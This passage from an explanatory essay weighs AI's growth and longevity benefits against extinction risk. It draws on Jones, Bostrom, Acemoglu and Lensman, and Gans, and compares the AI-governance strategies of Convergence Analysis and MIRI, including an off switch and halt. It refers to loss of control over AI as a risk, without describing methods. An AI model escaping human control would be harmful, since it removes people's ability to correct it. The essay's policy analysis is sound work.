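Longer lives matter much more than faster growth, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. For an AI that brings 10% growth, the highest acceptable one-off risk is 4.9% on the cautious assumption. If the AI also halves the death rate, that rises to 29%. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both imply that people should accept large risks only if they expect AI to keep them alive much longer.

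Jones models the choice between using AI and stopping, but not the option of waiting until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had found a local optimum and missed a better solution. In the corrected version, a pause is the better choice in some cases. Anyone using such models to set policy should probably have someone else rerun them first.

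### Learning before it is too late to switch back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) leave extinction aside and ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, society doesn't know at first whether a disaster will happen, but it learns over time. The crucial assumption, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises it, is that some sectors may be unable to return to the old, safe technology after a disaster. They conclude that adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up as the evidence improves.

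More surprisingly, they find that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the published version, limits this result to cases where damages are large and grow with the technology's productivity. Suppose a hospital system can adopt Hygeia now or wait a year for better evidence. Waiting loses one year's gain, but adopting a harmful system that it cannot remove brings damage every year afterwards, and that damage grows with the technology. If damage starts at one unit and grows every year, including the first, ten years of it add up to about 11 units at 2% growth and 31 at 20%.

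*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a paper in Economic Policy, reports the economist Joshua Gans's view that a pause is worth having only if people can learn about the harms while it lasts. A small hospital pilot would let them learn about misdiagnoses, but they would have to learn about loss of control or help with pathogens from laboratory tests.

### Whose losses count

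Better data would not settle every input. Extinction is irreversible, and most people would want a margin of safety for that reason alone. Jones notes that his calculation treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance that everybody dies, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think the second is much worse, and they should be willing to give up more of the gains from AI to avoid it. But delay also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure. A pause could also become permanent or end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

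People also differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying this year, expects a successful AI to save her, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. For her, *b* is about 10%, and a year's delay would have to remove the entire risk to break even. A healthy 20-year-old has a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, so a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk for higher living standards. Both results assume that the benefits reach these people, since someone who shares the risk of extinction but could never afford the treatment has little reason to want an earlier launch.

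Actual opinions don't follow this pattern neatly. Haggstrom is 58 and opposes speeding up, because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Parents and grandparents also care about people who have longer to live than they do.

The weight given to people not yet born can matter more than any other assumption. If the benefits would last a million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of them, so with *p* at 10% the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.00009 percentage points. Almost any useful safety work would meet that test. Bostrom's decision to count only existing people therefore largely determines his answer, though he presents that approach as one perspective among several.

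Jones finds an exception. If AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91% on the cautious assumption, because future generations would live longer too. But he compares AI now with no AI ever. Future generations would still get those longer lives after a ten-year delay, so the exception is an argument against a permanent ban but only a weak argument against a temporary one.

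### Ranking whole strategies

Two research groups have compared strategies without quantifying them. Convergence Analysis considers three. The first is cooperative development, in which governments regulate AI and help companies build defences before dangerous systems spread. The second is strategic advantage, in which the United States and its allies race to build powerful AI first and keep control of it. The third is a global moratorium.

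How cooperative development, a race and a moratorium rank depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could do any job that a remote worker can. Cooperative development comes first when alignment is easy or there are decades to work on it. With under five years left, the race becomes more attractive if alignment is fairly easy, since there is too little time for ordinary regulation. A moratorium comes first if alignment is very hard, unless such AI is a long way off. It also becomes more attractive when such AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easier. These rankings assume that each strategy is feasible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. In the same comparison, the moratorium ranks as the hardest of the three to bring about.

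MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its governance research assesses four scenarios by the risk of misuse of AI, loss of control over it, war and lasting authoritarian rule.

| Scenario | What happens | MIRI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to monitor and stop AI development, then probably use them | The best protection against loss of control; also reduces misuse and the risk of war |
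| US national project | The United States races to superintelligence | Very high risk of losing control, and a significant risk of war |
| Light touch | Companies make most of the decisions | Perhaps slightly less risk of war, but more misuse and nothing to prevent loss of control |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries threaten or attack each other's projects | Could lead to war, and companies might still build dangerous systems for profit |

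In their comparisons, MIRI and Convergence Analysis agree that racing is dangerous and that very hard alignment would be a strong reason to halt. They reach different conclusions mainly because MIRI expects loss of control by default and thinks superhuman AI is close, whereas Convergence Analysis leaves both questions open. A reader who applied MIRI's beliefs to Convergence Analysis's ranking would also choose a moratorium.

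Choosing criteria involves value judgements. Convergence Analysis puts preventing extinction first, then avoiding bad values or governments that nobody could later change, and it treats today's Western democracies as a minimum standard. It also counts the benefits that a moratorium would give up. MIRI would allow narrow medical AI during a halt, but none of its four criteria covers patients who die waiting for a cure. If the harm from delay is left out, any reduction in risk justifies delay, so MIRI's ranking will not persuade someone who shares Bostrom's concerns.

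The disagreement matters less for MIRI's fallback, which is to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. Registering chips and training inspectors would delay Hygeia very little, so *b* stays close to zero until governments order a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could support this fallback as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, if they trust the people who would control the switch.
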